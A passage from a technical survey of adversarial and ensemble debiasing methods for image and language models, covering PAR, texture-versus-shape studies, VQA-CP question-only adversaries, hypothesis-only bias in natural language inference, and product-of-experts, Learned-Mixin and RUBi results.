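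### One classifier at every position

The early layers, g, of a convolutional network convert an image x into a grid of vectors. Each vector has c numbers, one per channel, computed from a small patch of the image. The rest of the network, f, predicts the label y from the whole grid. PAR adds a patch classifier, h, which is trained to predict the same label from the vector at a single position.

On a grid with m rows and n columns, h makes mn predictions per image. Their average loss is

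L_patch = (1/mn) Σᵢⱼ ℓ(h(g(x)ᵢⱼ), y)

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss. Training then pursues two objectives at once:

- g and f change so as to lower ℓ(f(g(x)), y) − λL_patch.
- h changes so as to lower λL_patch.

In the basic version, h is a single fully connected layer. Running it at every position is the same calculation as a 1 × 1 convolution, which standard software performs in one step. With 64 channels and ten classes, h has 64 × 10 weights and ten constants, or 650 adjustable numbers, whatever the image size. All positions share these numbers, which saves computation and helps h detect local cues, since an informative patch of fur can appear anywhere in a photograph.

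The adversary h predicts the task label itself, which would normally put its objective in direct opposition to that of the classifier f. PAR avoids this only because h uses one patch at a time, while f uses all of them. Suppose an image consists of two patches, each independently equally likely to be striped or plain, and its class depends on whether they match. From one patch, h can do no better than 50% accuracy, while f can compare the two and always be right, so the encoder can satisfy both objectives. It cannot when a single patch is enough to identify the class, as a patch of zebra stripes nearly is, and λ then controls how much of that evidence the encoder keeps.

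### Three variants and a late start

Wang and colleagues tested three changes to the basic design:

- PAR_B ("broader") replaces the 1 × 1 convolution with a 3 × 3 one, so that h sees a position and its eight neighbours.
- PAR_M replaces the single layer with a three-layer network, which can also detect information stored in a nonlinear form.
- PAR_H ("higher") attaches h to the second convolutional layer, where each vector summarises a larger patch and more abstract features.

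None of the three consistently beats the basic version, and Wang and colleagues leave the choice to the user's understanding of the problem.

The timing of the adversarial training matters more. They first train the network normally, until it converges or for a set number of epochs, and only then switch on the adversary, which they describe as important for architectures such as AlexNet and ResNet. PAR can therefore also start from a pretrained network. A large λ can still harm accuracy at that point. On handwritten digits they tried values from 0.01 to 100, and smaller ones tended to work better. On ImageNet, λ = 1 was too strong unless they cut the learning rate sharply, and an excessive value usually harmed accuracy within the first few epochs.

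### Anything a patch can predict

PAR defines the bias feature as anything in a single patch that predicts the label. Colour, texture, a short piece of outline and a watermark all count equally, so the designer doesn't have to know which of them is misleading or how to compute it. But the adversary can't detect a bias that only shows up across many patches, such as the position of the object in the frame.

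The definition also covers local patterns that are valid evidence for the label. Wang and colleagues concede that PAR may not help in such cases, and may even reduce in-distribution accuracy. Among the sketches described below, for example, an ordinary AlexNet recognised three keyboards that PAR mistook for crossword puzzles. Two of the keyboards had missing keys, which made their overall layout look like a crossword grid. The detail of the individual keys might have identified them as keyboards.

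### Photographs with altered colours and textures

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it for 250 epochs, reaching about 92% accuracy on ordinary test images, then trained it with the adversary for another 150. They tested the network on images converted to grayscale, inverted in colour or passed through one of two Fourier filters.

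| Method | Gray | Inverted colours | Random filter | Radial filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.7 | 62.8 | 43.0 | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| DANN | 87.3 | 64.3 | 33.4 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| HEX | 87.6 | 62.4 | 42.5 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| PAR | 88.1 | 66.2 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| PAR_B | 87.9 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| PAR_M | 87.8 | 67.6 | 47.5 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| PAR_H | 86.9 | 62.7 | 40.8 | 61.4 | 62.9 |

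PAR and PAR_M gain about 2.5 points on average over the plain network, mostly on inverted colours and the random filter. DANN does worse than the plain network even though it had access to unlabelled copies of the altered test images. PAR_H also falls slightly below the plain network.

Wang and colleagues also measured the patch classifier's accuracy. Before the adversarial phase, it identified the class of an ordinary test image from one patch about 20% of the time, against 10% by chance. On images with altered colours its accuracy was 5%, presumably because the colours were now associated with the wrong classes. After training with PAR, its accuracy was 15% on ordinary images and 8% on those with altered colours. Both figures moved towards chance, but about half of the classifier's advantage over chance on ordinary images remained.

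Weak evidence from single patches can add up. Suppose each patch identifies one of two equally common classes 55% of the time. If 101 patches erred independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 84% of the time. Real patches overlap and resemble one another, so voting helps less, but the effect is still large. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is 70%, meaning that the right class, out of 1,000, is among its five best guesses 70% of the time. PAR penalises each patch separately, so it does not directly stop later layers from combining the weak evidence that remains.

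### Sketches

Averaged over the four styles of PACS, PAR scores 71.30% and PAR_H 72.08%, compared with 70.18% for HEX and 67.03% for plain AlexNet. PAR_H's lead over HEX comes almost entirely from sketches, where it scores 64.1% against 56.3%. HEX is slightly ahead on paintings and cartoons. Wang and colleagues point out that sketches are the only style in PACS without colour, so a network that relies on colour can't use it there.

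PACS has only seven classes, so they built a larger test, ImageNet-Sketch. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, restricted to black-and-white results. They took 100 images per class and deleted any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different object. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. The dataset has about 50,000 images, like the standard ImageNet validation set.

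They fine-tuned a pretrained AlexNet with PAR for five epochs on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested it on the sketches.

| Method | Best guess correct | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| HEX | 12.9% | 26.5% |
| PAR | 13.1% | 26.3% |
| DANN, given unlabelled sketches | 13.6% | 27.1% |
| PAR with extra data augmentation | 14.9% | 29.5% |

PAR raises AlexNet's accuracy by one percentage point, to about the same level as HEX. Extra data augmentation, meaning further random changes to the training images, adds nearly two more points. PAR correctly classified 1,617 sketches that AlexNet got wrong but misclassified 1,098 that AlexNet got right, so its predictions changed more than the small net gain suggests. Some of the new successes fit the theory. For example, AlexNet classified a drawing of an Afghan hound as a mop, while PAR classified it correctly as a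 dog. However, Wang and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and they present the explanation as a conjecture.

Later models such as CLIP recognise sketches far better, but their web-scale training data overlaps with this benchmark, as it does with PACS, which complicates the scores. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that at least 7.9% of the 200 million web images in a typical CLIP training set are sketches, paintings or other renditions (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Removing only the training images that closely resemble ImageNet-Sketch has a smaller effect, a relative drop of 10.8% according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023).

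### Do networks rely on texture?

HEX and PAR both assume that image networks rely too heavily on local cues. The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 96% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape 22% of the time and by texture 78%.

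In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that interpretation. The borrowed textures often carry colours and pieces of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference from reliance, because a network may follow texture when two cues disagree and still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph.

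Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture the images in the older preference test contained. They built 6,000 new images that each show either shape or texture clearly, and scored networks by how high the right class ranked among all predictions. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one, almost exactly even between texture and shape.

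To measure reliance on each kind of cue, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global or local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to gray. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

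| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 loses by far the most performance when local shape is removed. Better training of the same architecture more than doubles the performance it retains, so the weakness is not inherent to convolutional networks.

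The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 6 × 6 grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels across. Shuffling them preserves nearly all texture and any fragment much smaller than a piece, so a network that relied only on such fragments should lose little accuracy. The fall to 28% suggests that ResNet-50 uses larger contours and object parts. These are mostly too large for PAR's first-layer adversary to detect. In AlexNet, for example, a first-layer patch is 11 pixels across. If Burgert and colleagues are right, HEX and basic PAR both target cues of secondary importance for ordinary photographs, which might help explain the small gains from both methods. Moving the adversary to higher layers would reach local shape, but it would then penalise the network for recognising an ear or a wheel.

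Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling and smoothing may not do equal damage. A larger loss of accuracy can mean that the network relied more on the cue, or just that the alteration destroyed more of what distinguishes the categories. They estimate that damage with fixed, hand-designed image features. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

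SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

so if an alteration lowers J from 2 to 1.5, the SDI (semantic degradation index) is 0.25. Comparing alterations with similar SDI values, they found that all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shape. This points back to texture.

However, Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the comparison. They replaced shuffling, which creates false edges and mixes object with background, with a smooth distortion, and they used Gaussian blur to reduce texture. Even at settings they had not matched for damage, blur hurt four of the five networks more than the distortion did. Some of the reversal therefore comes from the choice of alteration. Gaussian blur also weakens outlines more than the edge-preserving filter does, so some of the loss they attribute to missing texture may come from missing shape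 information.

The dispute is still open, and the answer depends heavily on where one draws the line between texture and local shape. Texture does seem to cause some mistakes. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) examines natural photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence, and attributes the errors to textures that do not match the true label. But a network that ignored texture would probably do worse overall, since Kim and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to both shape and texture tended to have the highest ImageNet accuracy.

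### When local detail is the right evidence

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests on five medical and five satellite datasets, training a ResNet-50 from scratch on each. The medical models depended most on colour, except those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The satellite models also needed colour, and they lost much more accuracy than the others when texture was reduced. This makes sense because farmland and housing look like repeating patterns from above and have no characteristic outline.

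Applying HEX or PAR to satellite images could therefore remove the evidence that defines the classes. In medical images, even a single pixel can carry colour, so PAR would treat the colour of a stained cell as a bias. Suppression tests cannot show whether this is a mistake, because they measure which features a model uses, not which it should use. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether the colour reflects the disease or the laboratory's equipment.

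### Training on texture-poor copies

Another approach specifies the unwanted cue by example. The designer makes a copy of each photograph with little of its original texture, then uses gradient reversal to train the encoder so that an adversary cannot tell the photographs from the copies. Each copy has the same label as its original, so the adversary's target is independent of the class, and the adversary need not conflict with the task as it does in PAR. But if making the copies also damages shape or removes colour, the encoder learns to discard those too.

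Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, repainted photographs in the styles of random paintings, as Geirhos and colleagues had done to create a training set called Stylized-ImageNet. He fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on photographs alone, on photographs mixed with repainted copies, and on the same mixture with an adversary. The top-5 accuracies on his two harder datasets were:

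| Training | Dog breeds, photographs | Dog breeds, repainted | Food, photographs | Food, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 94.6% | 34.5% | 92.9% | 18.2% |
| Mixture | 92.6% | 75.7% | 89.7% | 73.3% |
| Mixture with adversary | 93.9% | 77.6% | 90.4% | 73.9% |

Nearly all the improvement on repainted images comes from including such images in training. The adversary adds 0.6 to 1.9 points. Training on the mixture lowers accuracy on photographs, and the adversary recovers part of that loss. On two easier datasets, of dice and of cats and dogs, the adversary gives no gain.

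*Towards Domain Adversarial Methods to Mitigate Texture Bias* (Kashyap, Aithal and colleagues, 2022) uses both repainted images and edge maps, which are line drawings that software extracts from photographs. It reports higher test accuracy than standard training on three subsets of ImageNet. It also reports high accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, and on NICO, another dataset whose images differ from the training data. Brochu's results suggest that the adversary may not be responsible for all of a gain over standard training, because adding the altered copies can account for most of it.

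Small gains in this field also need repeated runs to be convincing. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained a plain ResNet-50 ten times and did the same for seven alternatives meant to reduce texture bias, one of which, SagNet, uses an adversary. On datasets that differed from all the training data, none of the seven was significantly better than plain training. Their test compares rankings across a handful of datasets, so it can miss real effects that vary between datasets. For example, training on Stylized-ImageNet raised accuracy on edge drawings from 22.6% to 58.4% but lowered it on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 73.8% to 55.9%.

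When training stopped also had a large effect. If Kalischek and colleagues kept the version of the plain network that was most accurate on ordinary validation images, it scored 22.6% on edge drawings, compared with 32.6% if they kept the version that did best on the drawings. That ten-point difference is several times PAR's average gain on CIFAR-10.

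## Question-only and hypothesis-only adversaries in language tasks

PAR's patch classifier predicts the label from a small part of an image. Many language tasks allow a cleaner version of the same idea because their inputs come in separate pieces, such as a question and a photograph, or two sentences to compare. If a model often gives the right answer from only one piece, it is probably using a bias feature, so it can serve as a bias extractor.

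### Questions that give away the answer

In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives a photograph and a question about it, and usually picks its answer from a list of a thousand or more. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. In VQA v1, a widely used dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "yes" is the right answer to 87% of those that begin "Do you see a".

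*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that a model given only the question scores 48.2% on VQA v1. SAN, a popular network that also receives the image, scores 55.9%, so the image adds less than eight points. A second version, VQA v2, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, but the question-only model still scores 43.0%.

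Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged both datasets into a test called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They pooled the questions and grouped those with the same opening words and answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white". They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, while making sure that nearly every word in the test questions also appeared in training. As a result, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

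The question-only model's score falls to 20.2% on VQA-CP v1 and 16.0% on v2. SAN's score falls almost as far, to 26.9% and 25.0%, which suggests that it relied heavily on the question.

Nearly all the test questions in VQA-CP are bias-conflicting, so the bias feature is not independent of the answer in the test set, and VQA-CP does not measure unbiased accuracy. A network can do well by ignoring how common each answer was in training or by avoiding the answers that were common.

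### An adversary that reads only the question

In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) attached an adversary to the VQA network's question encoder, which converts the question into a vector q. The adversary is a small two-layer network that predicts the answer from q alone. Its reversed gradient reaches only the question encoder, so the rest of the VQA network trains on the task as usual.

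As in PAR, the adversary's target is the task label, which creates a conflict even when the data has no misleading bias. Suppose half the questions ask for a color, either black or white, and half ask for a sport, either tennis or skiing, with all four answers equally common. The wording of a question indicates which kind of answer is needed, but not which color or sport is in the picture. An adversary that can detect the kind of question is right 50% of the time, compared with 25% otherwise. The reversed gradient therefore pushes the encoder to hide whether the question is about a color or a sport, even though the main model needs that information to answer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a strong adversary can remove even this basic information.

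They added a second term to encourage the network to use the image. It depends on entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of predicted probabilities is:

L_H = H(answer given q) − H(answer given q and the image)

The adversary supplies the first entropy and the main model the second. If the adversary gives "blue" and "gray" equal probability for the color of the sky, its entropy is 1 bit. If the main model is 99% sure of "blue" after receiving the image, its entropy is 0.08 bits, and the difference is 0.92. The full objective for the main model is to minimize

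L_VQA − λ_Q L_QA − λ_H L_H

where L_VQA is the main model's loss and L_QA the adversary's. The cross-entropy loss L_QA is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong, whereas the entropy term favors an adversary that is merely unsure. Ramakrishnan and colleagues let L_H change only the question encoder. If it could change the other parts, they might produce confident or uncertain predictions regardless of their inputs.

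The table gives their results for SAN and for UpDn, a stronger network that first detects the objects in the image. The last column shows accuracy after retraining on the ordinary VQA v2 dataset.

| Training | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 | 52.41 |
| SAN, adversary | 27.24 | 54.50 | 14.91 | 16.33 | 52.18 |
| SAN, entropy term | 25.75 | 42.21 | 12.08 | 20.87 | 52.38 |
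| SAN, both | 33.29 | 56.65 | 15.22 | 26.02 | 52.31 |
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, adversary | 40.08 | 42.34 | 13.02 | 46.33 | 60.53 |
| UpDn, entropy term | 40.43 | 42.62 | 12.19 | 47.03 | 63.43 |
| UpDn, both | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |

The two terms work much better together than separately on SAN. The entropy term also makes training less sensitive to λ_Q. Without it, SAN's accuracy starts to fall once λ_Q passes about 0.2 and is much lower when λ_Q reaches 0.35.

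The overall gain on UpDn is only 1.4 points, but accuracy changes much more on individual question types. It rises by 23 points on yes/no questions and falls by more than 10 on "other" questions, such as those about colors and sports.

On VQA-CP v1, SAN's accuracy rises from 26.88% to 43.43% with both terms. The paper also reports a gain of 1.14 points from the adversary alone, but this can't be right, because no question category improved by more than 0.36 points.

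### Where the gains and losses fall

Grand and Belinkov examined this exchange more closely. They used the adversary without the entropy term on Pythia, a version of the UpDn design. They set aside a random 10% of the VQA-CP training questions so they could measure in-distribution accuracy without retraining on another dataset.

| Training | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | In-distribution |
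|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, no adversary | 37.87 | 42.58 | 14.16 | 42.71 | 65.79 |
| v1, adversary | 45.69 | 77.64 | 13.21 | 26.97 | 46.94 |
| v1, delayed adversary | 44.09 | 75.01 | 13.40 | 25.67 | 46.45 |
| v2, no adversary | 38.80 | 41.70 | 12.17 | 44.59 | 67.76 |
| v2, adversary | 36.33 | 59.33 | 14.01 | 30.41 | 50.63 |
| v2, delayed adversary | 42.33 | 59.74 | 14.78 | 40.76 | 56.90 |

On v1, the adversary raises test accuracy by 7.8 points but lowers in-distribution accuracy by 18.9 points. Yes/no questions account for the whole gain. For example, accuracy rises from 17% to 93% on questions that begin "is there a", but falls from 48% to 21% on those that begin "what color is the".

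Grand and Belinkov take the yes/no result as a sign that the network has learned, to some degree, to answer without relying on answer frequencies, but their in-distribution scores raise a doubt. The network with the adversary gets 77.6% of yes/no questions right on the test set but only 65.3% on held-out training questions. If it ignored these frequencies, the two scores should be similar. The gap suggests it has partly learned to prefer the answer that was rare in training, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. On v2 there is no such gap in favor of the test set.

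The losses on other questions fit the conflict described above. When asked what animal was in a picture, the network with the adversary answered "beach". It also got the color of mustard wrong, which most people could name without seeing the picture. For another question, it responded to a parrot's bright orange color rather than to the relevant part of the image. Grand and Belinkov conclude that the adversary makes the network rely too much on striking visual features and too little on the wording of the question.

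The adversary also destabilized training. On v2, no combination of weights beat the ordinary network until Grand and Belinkov delayed the adversary. In the best schedule, the weight inside the reversal layer stays at zero for the first 2,000 training steps, then rises steadily to its full value over the next 4,000. On v1, the delay slightly reduced accuracy. The ordinary network starts to overfit about twice as quickly on v1, so a delayed adversary may take effect only after the network has already overfit.

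All these settings were hard to choose fairly because VQA-CP has no validation set. Held-out training questions can show when to stop training, but they have the same bias as the training data, so using them to choose settings would favor the weakest adversary. Grand and Belinkov followed Ramakrishnan and colleagues in selecting models by their test scores, and they published results for a wide range of settings to make this clear. They tried 28 schedules for v2 and the 3.5-point gain is the best result, so it probably overstates the gain a designer would get without access to the test answers.

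### Hypotheses that give away the label

Natural language inference has a similar problem. The task is to decide whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, people wrote hypotheses to match a given premise and label. They often used the same tricks, such as contradicting a premise about a running dog by saying the dog is sleeping. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 85% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions.

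A model that receives only the hypothesis labels about 69% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used such a model as an adversary. Their main model, InferSent, encodes the two sentences separately, so the adversary could take the hypothesis vector alone as input. With adversarial training, the main model's test accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%.

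They also tried training without a separate adversary. For some training examples, they replaced the premise with a random one and reversed the gradient to the hypothesis encoder, which penalizes the network for finding the right label without a relevant premise. This reduced accuracy far more, to 78.3% on the ordinary test set and from 68.0% to 55.6% on SNLI-hard, a subset of test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

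Liu and colleagues measured the effect separately on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. They collected phrases that strongly predict a label in training, then selected test examples in which these phrases all predict the right label ("easy") or all predict a wrong one ("hard").

| Training on SNLI | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| With adversary | 81.6 | 92.5 | 59.9 |
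| With phrase weighting only | 84.1 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| With adversary and phrase weighting | 82.2 | 86.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with weights adjusted during training | 80.9 | 78.2 | 67.3 |

The adversary narrows the gap between easy and hard examples mainly by making the network worse on the easy ones, and it gains only one point on the hard ones. Phrase weighting, which trains the main model more heavily on examples without the telltale phrases, gains more on its own. The combined versions also give the adversary extra weight on examples that contain those phrases. The best result on hard examples therefore requires knowing which phrases carry the bias, which the partial-input model was supposed to make unnecessary.

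### Relearning the bias

An adversary that fails during training may just be a poor detector of the bias. Belinkov and colleagues checked for this by freezing the hypothesis encoder after training and fitting a new classifier to its output. The new classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so most of the bias remained in the encoder's output.

Part of the reason may be the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words before the encoder combines them. These were fixed, so the adversary could not change them. A classifier reached 63.3% even with an encoder that had random weights and used the same embeddings.

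Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained several adversaries at once. With n adversaries, the objective for the encoder is to minimize

(1 − λ) L_task − (λ/n) (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

where Lᵢ is the loss of adversary i. One plausible reason for this to help is that a single adversary uses only some of the directions in which the encoder stores the bias, and several with different starting weights cover more of them.

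After training, they froze the encoder and fitted 20 fresh classifiers to the hypothesis vectors. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy for each of four vector sizes.

| Adversaries in training | Vector length 256 | Vector length 512 | Vector length 1,024 | Vector length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
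| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Bias is harder to remove from longer vectors and takes more adversaries. At InferSent's usual length of 2,048, one adversary barely reduces the accuracy with which a new classifier can recover the bias. Twenty adversaries reduce it to 53%, still well above the 34% achieved by always guessing the most common label.

These adversaries and fresh classifiers were linear. When Stacey and colleagues fitted a nonlinear classifier after training with ten linear adversaries, it recovered 66%, as much as a linear classifier recovers when training used no adversary. Nonlinear adversaries reduced this only to 62%. The linear results therefore give some assurance about a main model whose own classifier is linear, but not about one whose classifier has hidden layers. A new classifier's ability to recover information also doesn't show that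 the main model uses it. Later work on text classifiers tests directly whether it does.

### Combining predictions instead of fighting over a representation

The same partial-input model can be used without an adversary. The designer adds its predictions to those of the main model during training and discards the partial-input model afterwards. Training then puts little pressure on the main model to learn what the partial-input model already supplies.

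Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model and fix its weights. If b is its list of probabilities for the possible answers and p is the main model's list, the simplest combination is a product of experts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each answer, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The loss is computed from p̂, but training updates only the main model.

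Suppose that 90% of bananas in the training images are yellow and 10% are green, and the bias-only model gives exactly these probabilities. If the main model starts out giving both colors equal probability, p̂ also assigns 90% to yellow and 10% to green. The gradient on the score of the right answer then has size 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for a yellow banana and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a green one, so each green banana has nine times as much effect on the main model's update as each yellow one.

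The combination also penalizes a main model that repeats the bias. If the main model also assigns yellow 90% without using the image, the product is 0.81 to 0.01, or nearly 99% yellow. This is too confident, since one banana in ten is green, and it raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.45. Before it learns anything from the image, the main model does best by giving both colors equal probability. HEX, by contrast, removes the reward for using texture without adding a penalty.

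Bayes' rule justifies multiplying the two models' predictions only if the bias feature and the rest of the input are independent given the answer. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding two markers to the start of each hypothesis, one that usually matches the label and another that shows whether the first is reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. It gave the class indicated by the marker an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. The main model was therefore biased against that class when used alone at test time.

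Learned-Mixin, their second method, lets the main model decide how much to trust the bias for each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

Here g(x) is a non-negative number that the main model computes from its last hidden layer. In VQA, the bias-only model's top answer to questions beginning "Is this a" was "no". The value of g was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense.

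The main model can defeat this arrangement by setting g to zero everywhere and learning the bias itself. A third version, Learned-Mixin +H, discourages this by adding to the loss

R = w · H(softmax(g(x) log b))

where H is entropy and w is a weight chosen by the designer. If g is zero, the bias term gives every answer the same probability, so its entropy is as high as possible. Lowering the entropy requires a larger g. In one reading-comprehension experiment, the penalty raised the average g from 0.13 to 5.16.

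RUBi, introduced by Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, trains the question-only model at the same time as the main model and uses it as a mask:

f_masked(v, q) = f(v, q) ⊙ σ(m(q))

Here f(v, q) is the main model's list of scores for image v and question q, m(q) is the output of the question-only network, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The sigmoid function σ keeps every entry of the mask between 0 and 1. In an illustration by Cadene and colleagues, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" for a yellow banana from 0.80 to 0.94, which lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. A second loss trains the question-only network to predict the answer but does not update the question encoder that this network shares with the main model.

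None of these methods is designed to make the question or hypothesis vector uninformative, which matters because the main model needs the full question to do the task. They can also use any predictor of the bias, not only one that receives a separate piece of the input. For example, many inference models predict "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words, and this overlap can't be detected from either sentence alone. Clark and colleagues built a bias-only model from measures of word overlap and tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on HANS, where overlap is misleading. The product of experts raised accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%. A simpler method, giving less weight to examples that the bias-only model got right, raised it to 69.2% instead.

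### Results on the same benchmarks

On VQA-CP v2, most of the ensemble methods beat the adversaries:

| Method | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary and entropy term (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 39.74 | 41.17 |
| Delayed adversary (Grand and Belinkov) | 38.80 | 42.33 |
| Product of experts | 39.18 | 39.93 |
| Learned-Mixin | 39.18 | 48.69 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 39.18 | 52.05 |
| RUBi on UpDn | 39.74 | 44.23 |
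| RUBi on its designers' own network | 38.46 | 47.11 |

RUBi also beats the adversary with the entropy term on SAN, by 37.6% to 33.3% on VQA-CP v2 and by 46.1% to 43.4% on VQA-CP v1. It moderately lowers accuracy on ordinary VQA v2, where the network introduced with RUBi lost 1.9 points when retrained with the method.

Some of these gains depend heavily on knowledge of the test. Learned-Mixin's bias-only model receives only the question's type, one of 65 based on the opening words, and Agrawal and colleagues used the same types to build VQA-CP. Clark and colleagues also chose the penalty weight w for Learned-Mixin +H on the test set, which they describe as an important caveat. The version without the penalty has no such weight, so its gain of 9.5 points is more trustworthy.

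The adversaries' gains are small, even compared with those of much simpler methods. Cadene and colleagues raised their network's accuracy from 38.5% to 42.1% by training it on a sample in which all the answers to each type of question were equally common. Grand and Belinkov gained about as much from their adversary.

In natural language inference, the ranking of methods depends on the test set. Stacey and colleagues trained on SNLI, measured the change in accuracy on SNLI, SNLI-hard and 11 other datasets, and compared their results with published ones for a product of experts.

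| Change in accuracy | Product of experts | 1 adversary | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| SNLI-hard | +4.2 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Average of all 13 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.5 |

The product of experts gains the most on the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, but does worse on ordinary SNLI. Twenty adversaries have the highest average gain, but about 80% of their total gain comes from two datasets, FN+ and SPRL. Without those two, the average gains are 0.5 points for the product of experts, 0.4 for one adversary and 0.6 for twenty. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

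### What a high score on VQA-CP means

The strongest criticism of VQA-CP is that a method can exploit the way the test was made. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) points out that the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set. For example, about 90% of the "Is there a" questions in the v1 training set have the answer "no". If the test set exactly reversed those shares, a program that used only the opening words of the question could answer "yes" to a random 90% of these questions and be right 82% of the time. One baseline in the paper works this way, drawing answers at random from the inverted training frequencies. Simple baselines like this one beat the best published methods on some types of question.

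The paper also objects to choosing models on the test set, since such a test is meant to simulate conditions the designer can't foresee. Its third objection is to retraining on VQA v2 to check in-distribution accuracy. Answers in VQA v2 are more evenly balanced, so a method that works by inverting frequencies has little to invert and appears harmless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues and Cadene and colleagues both measured the accuracy their methods lost this way, which may partly explain why the losses look so small beside the 11 to 19 points that Grand and Belinkov found on held-out VQA-CP questions. But Grand and Belinkov's networks also lost more than 11 points when retrained on the ordinary datasets, so this can't be the whole explanation.

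In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied HINT and SCR, two methods that train a network to pay attention to the parts of an image that people consider relevant. On VQA-CP v2, these raised UpDn's accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%, respectively. Replacing the human guidance with random regions made almost no difference, giving scores of 48.1% and 49.1%.

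They suspected that anything that disrupts the network's memory of the training answers would help, so they tried a penalty with no information about the bias at all:

L = BCE(P, A) + BCE(P, 0)

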